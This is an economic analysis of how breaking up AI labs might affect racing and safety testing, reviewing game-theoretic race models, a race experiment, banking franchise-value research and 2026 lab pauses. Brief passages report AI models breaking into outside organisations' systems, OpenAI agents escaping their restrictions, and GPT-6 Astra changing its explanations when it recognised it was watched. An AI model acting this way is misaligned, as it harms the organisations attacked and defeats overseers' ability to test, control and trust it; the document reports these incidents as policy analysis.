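These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. The row for three labs is therefore an input. The model's only result is how risk changes when a lab joins or leaves. A third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk and a fourth adds six. A fifth adds none because, with safety fixed at 5%, the labs have no more compute to move into research.

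The results depend heavily on the baseline chance of catastrophe. When Gan lowers it from 75% to 25%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose the 50% research share, because they would want to go faster even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a rapid takeoff, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but someone who thinks the danger is that low can't rely on the table.

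Gan also assumes that safety researchers make steady progress during a delay. If they learned nothing, waiting would only add exposure, and even labs under a common rule would not slow down.

### What one more lab adds

In the table, four labs running at a given pace are together no more dangerous than three at the same pace, because Gan divides the hazard among the labs to isolate the effect of changed incentives. The results leave out the added risk of having more labs where something can go wrong.

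Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each lab adds a fixed hazard of its own, so a lab no longer counts a smaller fraction of its hazard when another joins. Its share of the prize also shrinks as the field grows, which makes a small head start worth less. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle rises from 7.5% a month for two labs to 8.3% for three, then falls to 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Each lab can therefore spend less of its compute on research as the field grows beyond three. Total risk still rises with each added lab in his calculations, which run from one lab to five, because the added hazards outweigh each lab's greater caution.

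If the danger comes mostly from haste, having labs move at a common pace would remove most of it, however many labs there are. But if each lab carries its own danger, an extra lab adds risk even when every lab behaves well.

The prize matters more than either effect, and vertical separation could change the prize without adding a lab. As the previous section explained, a lab cut off from its parent's search engine or cloud business may earn less from having the best model. If the prize falls by two-thirds while κ and everything else stay the same, three labs cut the share of compute they use for research from 50% to about 8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. That 26-point drop is much larger than the six points a fourth lab adds. With the smaller prize and a fourth lab, the hurdle is 5.5%, well below the 8.3% for three labs and the full prize. So a breakup that added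 a competitor could still slow the race, provided it made leading less profitable.

Keeping the number of labs the same might not keep the race the same, because Gan's κ would also have to stay the same. Doubling κ sends three labs to the 95% limit. A rule barring model companies from selling apps could raise or lower κ. App makers would move quickly to whichever lab came first, which raises κ, but they would leave just as quickly for a better model, which lowers it.

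### Does a breakup divide a pool or add one?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model divides a fixed pool of resources among the competitors. Gan's model gives each lab its own compute, so a fourth lab has as many chips as each of the other three and does not reduce theirs.

If a court broke up OpenAI, the industry as a whole would at first have no more chips or staff than before. The model with a fixed pool fits this case best, and it predicts that more of the same resources would go into speed and less into safety. In Gan's model, a lab with half the compute and the same research share would take about 22 months to finish the takeoff period instead of 18. This delay is less reassuring than it looks because Gan assumes that safety researchers' rate of learning depends on their share of compute, not on the total. A real safety team that lost half its chips and colleagues would probably learn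 more slowly.

If investors funded both halves of OpenAI generously, each might grow within a few years as large as OpenAI would have been, and Gan's case of a fourth lab would then describe the breakup better. The same would be true if Google spun off DeepMind and then built a new lab from its own data centres. Even then, the pool of compute may stay partly fixed for a while, because chipmakers can't expand quickly and a new lab's chips may have to come out of another buyer's order.

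Most proposals for vertical separation fit neither case. They mainly change how much money each lab has, so the critical market size and the size of the prize are more relevant to them than the effect of adding competitors.

### One careful lab, a common rule and open research

Gan finds that one lab's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule would, which may limit what a breakup could achieve by freeing a cautious developer from a hasty parent company. If one of three labs cuts its research to 0.06%, the level a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring. The proportion is similar for milder restraint. If one lab cuts to 10%, the probability is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

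Rivals may also respond to one lab's restraint by speeding up. In Gan's model, when labs are nearly level, rivals slow down too only if the prize, as a multiple of each lab's other business, is greater than N(N−2), where N is the number of labs. That threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. One lab's restraint improves its rivals' odds of winning. With few labs and a large prize, a rival that already expects to win then has less reason to hurry, whereas with many labs, each starts with poor odds, and better odds make a further head start more valuable. Gan's baseline multiple is 3, which is on the threshold for three labs and far below it for four. A fourth lab would therefore make a small act of restraint less likely to spread, although in his calculations four labs are already racing at the upper limit.

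Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, a firm that can credibly commit to moving cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. But such a commitment is hard to make credible. In Gan's model, a pledge by all three labs to keep to the common pace would fail without enforcement because each lab would gain by breaking it. He therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord asks for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In his model, raising the share of compute every lab devotes to safety to 25% would cut the risk to about 54%, though the labs would race harder in response.

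Gan finds one other way to slow labs to the common pace. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, so there would be no contest for the prize. Each lab would also take into account all the hazard it added, because its research would speed up everyone's progress. The hurdle would then fall to r, as it does under a common rule, regardless of the number of labs.

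A breakup order could require something like this, much as AT&T's 1956 settlement opened up its patents. But the result depends on complete and immediate publication. A delay of a few months would give the publishing lab a head start again, as would keeping some research private. Foreign rivals could also read everything published. Gan also treats the danger as misalignment, AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. He leaves out the possibility that someone uses published findings to build a weapon, the usual objection to openness at the frontier.

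### When rivals can't see each other's progress

A common pace may be possible without a regulator if labs can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm can at full speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes beyond that, both firms face a growing chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

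Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1−g)(α−β), the danger is too small to restrain anyone. The firms can't sustain a common safe pace, because either would gain by racing ahead.
- Between that figure and (1−g)α, the firms can settle into racing or into pacing. Both would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone if the other is determined to race.
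- Above (1−g)α, pacing can last, but racing at full speed regardless of what the other firm does no longer makes sense.

When α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 0.9 of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival releases them, after a fixed lag, so a firm that breaks a common pace can build a lead before the other notices. Pacing survives any lag if the danger is high enough but fails even with a very short lag if the danger is low enough. In the middle range, it survives only if the lag is short enough. Raising the hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly triples the longest lag that pacing can survive, given the first set of profit figures above and a hazard that stays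 constant whenever capabilities exceed safety.

Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once and can use the information only to decide when to take more risk, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and can punish a rival that speeds up, which makes agreements possible. Real labs make repeated decisions, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better on this point.

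Their model has only two firms, so it can't show how adding a third or fourth would change the race. Presumably each lab would have more rivals to watch, and one hidden project could be enough to end the common pace. OpenAI and Anthropic already have stronger models than they have released. Vertical separation might make projects harder to hide, because a lab that rents all its compute has at least one outside supplier that can see how much it uses.

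### What people do when they fall behind

All of these results assume that labs calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race, analysing the choices of 338 online participants in 172 pairs. Each participant played one of two competing companies, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in the round itself, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

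The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group.

The researchers registered two predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. People facing a 90% maximum risk were no more careful than people facing 60%, and a separate test of how much people like to gamble did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so a new experiment is needed to confirm what they found.

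The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out a control for each player's first choice. Players who had just chosen Unsafe took slightly more risks when they were ahead. This may be partly because players who keep choosing Unsafe tend to get ahead.

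A breakup could easily create laggards, such as a DeepMind without Google's money or whichever half of a divided lab lost the better researchers. The experiment gives only slight reason to expect a laggard to cut corners because it is behind. But the imitation effect suggests that once any lab cuts corners, the others may follow, and each additional lab is another that could be the first to do so.

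The setting also differs from the AI industry. The loser got no prize and only the winner bore the danger, whereas a real lab that falls behind can still earn money from cheaper models, and its accidents can hurt everyone. A lab that can earn enough without leading has less reason to take risks to catch up than one whose investors will leave unless it regains the lead.

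## How rivalry changes release dates and safety testing

In the race models above, labs choose how fast or how carefully to work, but a lab with a finished model must also choose whether to release it now or test it further. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model this simpler choice for two competing firms in *AI Safety and Competition*. They find that rivalry can make firms release too early, but can also make them wait too long because each hopes to learn from the other's mistakes.

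### Releasing now or testing first

The model has two periods. Each firm starts with a finished AI model that may be unsafe. It can release the model in the first period, or spend that period testing and decide in the second whether to release it. A safe model earns 1 per period if it is the only one on the market. An unsafe model causes an accident as soon as it goes on sale, and the firm then pays a liability, L, and withdraws it. Tests never flag a safe model as unsafe, but they miss some unsafe ones. If both firms are selling, each gets half the profit or half the loss. If one firm releases a safe model first and the other joins in the second period, the first keeps more than half the market.

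The two models' risks are also correlated, because labs build their models in similar ways. An accident at one firm is therefore evidence that the other firm's model is riskier than thought.

Suppose the correlation is perfect, so the models are either both safe or both unsafe, and the chance that they are unsafe is 60%. An accident costs 1, as much as a monopolist earns in one period. Tests catch an unsafe model 90% of the time, and a firm that releases first keeps 90% of the market. These numbers are invented, but with them the formulas of Choi and colleagues give each firm's expected profit:

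- If both release now, each earns 1 over the two periods when the models are safe and loses 0.5 when they aren't. The average is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.10.
- If both test first, each earns 0.5 when the models are safe, which contributes 0.20. When they are unsafe, a firm releases only if its own test misses the fault, which costs it 0.057 on average. That leaves 0.143.
- If only one releases now, it earns 1.9 when the models are safe and loses 1 when they aren't, for an average of 0.16. The other earns 0.04, from the tenth of the market it can still win later.

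Both firms would be better off if both tested than if both released now. But each earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Releasing now raises a firm's profit from 0.143 to 0.16 if its rival is testing, and from 0.04 to 0.10 if its rival is also releasing now. Both therefore release, and the chance of an accident is 60% instead of about 11%. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

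The table compares this case with two others.

| | Strong first-mover advantage | Weak advantage, poorer tests | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the models are unsafe | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Share the first mover keeps | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Unsafe models that tests catch | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Both release now | 0.10 each | 0.10 each | −0.125 each |
| Both test first | 0.143 each | 0.069 each | 0.054 each |
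| One releases now, the other tests | 0.16 and 0.04 | 0.04 and 0.16 | −0.275 and 0.025 |
| What the firms do | Both release | Both test | Both test |
| What would earn them most together | Both test | At least one releases | Both test |

When tests are poor, the firms can learn much more from a real release. But neither wants to go first, because its rival could free-ride by watching what happened and then taking 40% of the market at no risk. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. It costs the firms money, but it may make the public safer. They show that if an accident would do great harm to society, and the two periods matter about equally, it is best for neither firm to release in the first period.

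With the higher risk, each firm tests for its own sake, so rivalry changes nothing.

Sometimes the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If the firms have a strong first-mover advantage and the chance that a model is unsafe is 62% instead of 60%, a firm does better to test if its rival tests (a payoff of 0.131 against 0.102) but better to release if its rival releases (0.070 against 0.038). Choi and colleagues attribute early releases of this kind, where each firm would have waited if it trusted the other to wait, to "fear of missing out".

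### What makes an early release more likely

A larger first-mover advantage makes premature release more likely. With an accident cost of 1 and equally weighted periods, immediate release is worthwhile even for firms acting together when the chance of unsafe models is below 50%. A race to the bottom can occur between 50% and about 64% if the first mover keeps 90% of the market, or between 50% and about 55% if it keeps 60%. Above these ranges the typical problem is too little entry, and beyond about 73% there is no distortion.

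These chances are so high only because the accident in the example costs so little. The lower limit is 1/(1 + L), so if an accident cost a firm 99 times its profit for a period (L = 99), the conflict could begin at a risk of 1%.

Correlation also makes a race more likely. If both models are probably safe or unsafe together, a lab with a safe model can expect a competitor soon, so it gains more by releasing early. This matters for a horizontal breakup because the two halves of a divided lab could start with copies of the same model. With the numbers in the table's first column, an undivided lab would test, since testing earns it 0.34 and immediate release earns it 0.20, and it would have a 6% chance of releasing an unsafe model. Two labs with identical models would both release immediately, raising the chance of an unsafe release to 60%. With some other values, both halves would still test,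 so the example doesn't show that a split usually has this effect.

Recent events suggest the correlation between real labs is high. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had broken into outside organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta blamed a misconfigured test, so some of the correlation may come from how labs run their tests.

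In most of the cases Choi and colleagues examine, a race is most dangerous when test quality is intermediate, so better tests do not always reduce the danger. If tests are very poor, the firms learn little by waiting and would release early even if they cooperated. With the first column's numbers but tests that catch only 75% of unsafe models, the two firms would earn more in total from immediate release than from testing. Test quality is a problem for AI labs because models are getting better at noticing tests. GPT-6 Astra recognised when researchers were watching it and changed its explanations to suit them, according to *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* in Tom's Hardware.

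Vertical separation could weaken the first-mover advantage. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage partly to switching costs, since an AI agent that has learned a customer's habits is hard to replace, and partly to the data a lab collects from its users. Both would matter less if labs could not own apps, but a lab could still use its best model to build the next one faster.

Making firms pay for accidents would not remove the incentive to release early. Choi and colleagues calculate that liability should equal D/(1 + C), where D is the harm to society and C is the benefit to consumers per unit of profit. If the harm is 100 and consumers gain 4 for every 1 the firm earns, liability should be 20. Full liability would make a firm too cautious, because it would bear all the harm but keep only a fifth of the benefit. However, setting liability at D/(1 + C) only aligns the firms' joint interest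 with society's, so each firm may still gain by releasing before the other.

The model is a limited guide to breakups. It has only two firms, so it can't show the effect of adding a third. The firms choose when to release, but not how much to spend on safety. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe AI system before it does more damage, which isn't true once the firm has published the weights for anyone to download.

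### Competition among a developer's customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that competition can increase spending on safety. The competitors in Tsoy's analysis are companies that buy an AI model from a single provider and build products on it. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

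The provider first chooses how much data to collect for safety training, then bargains with each agency over its fee. Each agency can add its own safety training before the agencies compete for travellers. More training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so it has a stronger incentive to invest than the industry as a whole does. Its incentive is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times the industry's, where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. If doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents, each agency ends up with about 1.5 times as much data as would maximise the industry's profit.

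The provider spends more when more agencies buy from it, because one round of training makes the product safer for all of them and each fee lets the provider recover part of the benefit. Suppose the provider charges flat subscriptions and the value of its data to agencies grows with the square root of the amount. Doubling the number of agencies then quadruples the data it collects, as long as the agencies still do some training themselves. But if the provider captures only half of each agency's gain, it collects a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry.

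Adding agencies doesn't always make the chatbots safer. When the provider does more safety training, the agencies do correspondingly less, and competition leaves each of them with less profit to invest. Total safety training therefore falls at first as agencies are added, and rises only once there are enough of them for the provider to do all the training itself.

Choi and colleagues' firms lose part of the market when they take time to test, while Tsoy's provider spends money on safety but loses no time. The harm also falls on different people. Tsoy's accidents hurt the buyer, who will pay for a safer model, and he excludes catastrophic risks, which would mostly harm people outside the deal. When several of his providers compete, fees fall but safety spending doesn't change. However, he assumes that switching providers is difficult, and his providers don't race to release first.

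A horizontal breakup would increase rivalry among developers, so Choi and colleagues' model fits it better. A rule barring labs from owning apps would instead create more independent buyers, as in Tsoy's model. This could encourage labs to prevent the everyday failures that buyers notice, such as abusive replies or bad advice. But separation would also weaken the incentive each app gives a lab to invest in safety. An integrated company keeps the whole benefit when its lab makes its own app safer, while a separate lab has to share that benefit with the app's owner. If the lab keeps half, it needs about two buyers of similar size to have as much reason to invest as before.

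### Shorter tests and looser promises

There are public signs of the early releases that Choi and colleagues describe. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, which could explain some of the difference.

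Safety documents have also arrived late or not at all. In spring 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before it published a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks. Google called the early version experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without an equivalent document, saying it wasn't a frontier model. A lab may have run the tests without publishing a document, but outsiders can't check.

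More recently, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that an outside review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches in three and a half years at OpenAI, an average of one every three and a half months. He resigned and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next".

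Robinson mainly objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. In Choi and colleagues' model, this is a sensible way to learn if accidents are small and the company can withdraw the product. Robinson thinks advanced AI needs the kind of safeguards used in nuclear power and aviation, where people can't rely on learning from accidents. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

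Two labs' safety frameworks take rivals' behaviour into account. One is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the decision and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

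Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its safety policy. It had previously promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, although a footnote already let it lower the required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new version, under which Anthropic will delay dangerous models "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

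OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival has released, while Anthropic's new condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic is. If every lab adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one lab at a time would have to delay, and none would when the leaders were level. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves in much the same way, taking only as much care as its lead allows. If a breakup produced two equally strong labs, such promises would remain, but nothing would trigger them.

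The clauses are good evidence that labs consider their rivals when they set safety rules, but weaker evidence of what the labs do. Axios also describes how quickly one lab can replace another. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. That dispute was about how customers use a model, though, not how long a lab tests it.

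### The pauses of 2026

AI labs have not raced steadily faster, and several slowed down in the second half of 2026. In August, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After another incident in September, it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, which the Associated Press also reported. Both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions, and those incidents most likely explain them. The pauses do not show that rivalry had stopped mattering, since OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after the largest run resumed.

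OpenAI then dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, one of its executives told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and that the company had not made enough progress on alignment. He offered the decision as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. The cancellation is evidence that a bad test result can stop a launch despite competition. But a race to the bottom in Choi and colleagues' sense comes from cutting testing short, and one cancelled release can't show whether other models were tested for long enough. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an upgrade and kept its main product.

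Anthropic (2026) said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that, after finding its models had broken into three organisations during tests, it halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The incident explains these decisions better than concern for reputation does. Unlike delaying a release, stopping an evaluation removes a source of information about the model until the lab can run the test safely.

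Meta's case is harder to interpret. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The previous month, Meta had disclosed that Muse had hacked another company. That incident may explain the delay, but Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he also had a reason to present Meta as careful.

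The number of rivals does not explain well the change from shorter tests to pauses, because much the same companies led the market in spring 2025 and in autumn 2026. Between those dates, the models became more capable, the incidents became public, and governments and customers became more attentive.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks, though the company had disclosed no new accident of its own. KTVU quotes him as wanting to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", although he still considers a complete pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Reputation is a plausible motive, since Anthropic markets itself as the careful lab, and Axios reported that its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic could also better afford a delay than before, because its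 stock market listing had raised $81 billion eleven days earlier. OpenAI had just withdrawn the model that would have competed with Anthropic's next one.

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that labs' safety views are often sincere but that commercial interests matter too. Cheaper models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, are catching up with the American leaders, and stricter rules could slow these competitors. This incentive might explain why a lab would call for regulation, but not why it would delay its own model. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that the leading closed American models are just over four months ahead of the downloadable ones. If competitors keep their pace, a six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead.

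## Whether high profits make firms more careful

If Anthropic's stock market listing made it easier for the company to wait, other labs with plenty of money may be more careful too. Economists have a version of this idea for banks, called the franchise-value hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a bank that expects large profits for years avoids gambles that could close it, and competition makes banks less careful by shrinking those profits. If the same is true of AI, a breakup could make labs less careful even without adding competitors.

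### What a bank stands to lose

Banks can gamble with other people's money. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000), model a bank that takes deposits and then chooses between prudent loans and a gamble. The gamble earns less than the prudent loans on average, but it earns the bank more if it succeeds. If it fails, the regulator closes the bank, and the depositors or their insurer take the losses. The bank stays prudent as long as

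G ≤ (1 − p) × δ × F

Here G is the extra profit the bank expects this year from gambling, and p is the chance that the gamble succeeds. F is the franchise value, the present value of the future profits the bank would lose by failing. The discount factor, δ, converts next year's money into today's and is close to 1 for a patient bank. The bank therefore compares its gain now with the chance of failure multiplied by the cost of failure.

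Suppose a prudent bank earns $10 million a year and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Its franchise value is 10/(1 − 0.9), or $100 million. A gamble with a 90% chance of success would add $6 million to this year's expected profit, but the expected loss of franchise value from failure is 0.1 × 0.9 × 100, or $9 million, so the bank stays prudent. If new competitors cut its annual profit to $5 million, its franchise value falls to $50 million and the expected loss to $4.5 million. The gamble still adds $6 million, so the bank takes it. A bank close to failing has almost nothing to lose and will take nearly any gamble, which economists call gambling on resurrection.

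Firms can become less careful before competition arrives. *Franchise Value and the Dynamics of Financial Liberalization* (2002) argues that announcing a future liberalisation lowers franchise value immediately. If the bank in the example learns that its profits will halve in two years, its expected cost of failure drops at once to about $5 million, and the bank starts gambling. A long antitrust case could have the same effect on an AI company that expected to lose it.

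Regulators usually try to make banks more careful by requiring them to hold more capital, so that owners risk more of their own money. Hellmann and colleagues show that this can instead lead banks to take more risk. Capital is expensive, so holding more of it reduces a bank's franchise value, the future profits it would lose by failing. If the bank is patient enough, this effect outweighs that of the extra money at risk. An AI equivalent would be to make labs set aside reserves for accidents, which would also reduce the profits that give them a reason to be careful.

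Hellmann and colleagues would add a ceiling on the interest that banks pay depositors. Without one, a bank that plans to gamble can offer a higher rate and take customers from prudent banks, because it expects to earn more on each deposit. Limiting the number of banks also raises franchise value, but the remaining banks can still bid against one another for deposits. A cautious AI lab is like a prudent bank if a competitor can use the money and time it saves on testing to win customers.

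### The evidence from banking

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tried to explain why American banks got into serious trouble in the 1980s and not earlier. The government had insured deposits for a flat fee for about fifty years, so banks already had a reason to take excessive risks. Keeley argued that growing competition reduced the value of a banking licence, which led banks to take more risk and hold less capital. In a working paper of the same title, he tested this on 85 large banking companies between 1970 and 1986. Companies that the stock market valued highly relative to their assets held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer. But a well-run bank may be both more valuable and safer, however much competition it faces.

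Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence up to then "mixed" and argued that competition can make banks safer. Their argument depends on borrowers also choosing how much risk to take. A bank with few competitors charges high interest, which drives away cautious borrowers and pushes the rest towards riskier projects that might cover the cost. Competition lowers interest rates, so borrowers are more likely to repay.

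Cheaper loans also bring in less interest, however, and banks use the interest from borrowers who repay to cover losses on those who don't. Suppose a bank lends $100 and will owe its depositors $102 after a year. If it charges 10% interest, it can survive losing 7.3% of its loans. If it charges 6%, it can survive losing only 3.8%. The lower rate therefore makes the bank safer only if it cuts defaults by about half. Martinez-Miera and Repullo combined these effects in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010) and found that adding banks to a concentrated market reduces the risk of failure at first but increases it beyond some point.

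Later tests also disagree. Boyd, Jalal and De Nicolò found no trade-off between competition and stability. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, found a large one. Between 1982 and 1995, American states lifted their bans on banks from other states, at different times and for different states. Jiang and colleagues used these changes to estimate how much new competition each of 446 banking companies faced from 1987 to 1995. They assumed, for example, that when California admitted banks from Arizona, banks in southern California would face more new competition than banks in the north. They could therefore compare banks in the same state and year, which rules out explanations such as a statewide recession.

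Jiang and colleagues estimate that a bank's share price was about 48% more volatile when it faced strong competition (the 75th percentile) than when it faced weak competition (the 25th). Profits and franchise values also fell, and banks moved into what the 2023 published version calls riskier services. A volatile share price doesn't mean a bank is failing, though, and the 2017 version cites an earlier study by Jayaratne and Strahan, which found that removing these bans reduced bad loans. Jiang and colleagues also found no effect when they used cruder measures that treat all banks in a state alike.

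Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, looked at defaults directly. In the United States in the late nineteenth century, opening a national bank required twice as much capital in a town of more than 6,000 people as in a smaller one, which let them compare otherwise similar places. Where less capital was required, banks lent more and the local economy grew more, but banks also took more risk and were more likely to default.

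The studies that isolate changes in competition most carefully therefore tend to support the franchise-value hypothesis, at least for American banks. They give no reason to expect effects of the same size in AI, where firms take different risks and failure has different consequences.

### Profits a lab has and profits it hopes to win

The equivalent gamble for an AI lab would be to release a model after too little testing, and failure would be an accident serious enough to destroy the business. The profits from its existing products, like a bank's franchise value, give the lab a reason to test longer. But a prudent bank can expect its profits to continue, whereas a lab that delays a release may lose the chance to lead the market, and the profits it hopes to earn by leading give it a reason to hurry.

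Let W be the value of leading, q the amount by which rushing raises the lab's chance of leading, and a the extra risk of a ruinous accident. The lab completes its tests if

q × W ≤ a × δ × F

In the table, δ is 0.9, and rushing raises the chance of leading by 4 percentage points and adds a 10% risk of ruin. All the numbers are invented, and the amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Value of existing business (F) | Value of leading (W) | Gain from rushing | Expected cost of an accident | What the lab does |
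|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a breakup | 100 | 200 | 8 | 9 | Tests |
| Existing business halves | 50 | 200 | 8 | 4.5 | Rushes |
| Existing business halves, value of leading falls by 60% | 50 | 80 | 3.2 | 4.5 | Tests |

The lab tests if the value of leading (W) is no more than 2.25 times the value of its existing business (F). A breakup therefore makes a lab more careful if it reduces W by a larger proportion than F, and less careful if it reduces F by a larger proportion than W.

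Splitting OpenAI in two would probably make both halves less careful, because each would start with about half the customers while the reward for leading the market would be nearly as large as before. A rule barring labs from owning apps is harder to judge, since it would take away both subscription income and part of the reward for leading. Gan's race model gives each lab an ordinary business in addition to the prize. By his formula, halving the ordinary business of three labs raises the hurdle for another month of delay from 8.3% to about 10.8%, a slightly larger increase than adding a fourth lab causes.

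All of this assumes that an accident would cost the lab its business. The regulator in Hellmann and colleagues' model closes every bank whose gamble fails, but no regulator does that to AI labs. After models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside systems in 2026, all four companies stayed in business, and investors still bought Anthropic's shares in November. A worse accident might put a lab out of business. But if a lab expects to survive its accidents, a is close to zero, and even a very large franchise value gives it little reason to wait. Google's advertising profits make DeepMind careful only if an accident with Gemini could damage the advertising business.

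### Why an established company may be slow to replace its own product

A company has less to gain from a new product if it would replace one that already makes money. Economists call this the replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Suppose a search engine earns $100 billion a year, and an AI assistant that made it obsolete would earn $120 billion. The search company would gain only $20 billion a year by launching the assistant, while a newcomer would gain the full $120 billion and so has much more reason to hurry. By this logic, spinning off a lab owned by a search company would speed the lab up.

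But if a rival is about to launch an assistant anyway, the search company would lose its $100 billion whatever it did, so launching first would be worth $120 billion to it as well. The replacement effect therefore slows an established company only while it believes its old product is safe from rivals.

### Losses larger than the company

A company can lose no more than its franchise value, which limits how much care it has a financial reason to take. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and releasing a model carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the company and cost the world $100 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion for the company and $100 billion for the world. If the company cares only about money, it will delay the release only if the delay costs it less than $1 billion. Doubling the company's value raises that limit to $2 billion, still 2% of the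 $100 billion it would be worth spending for the world as a whole.

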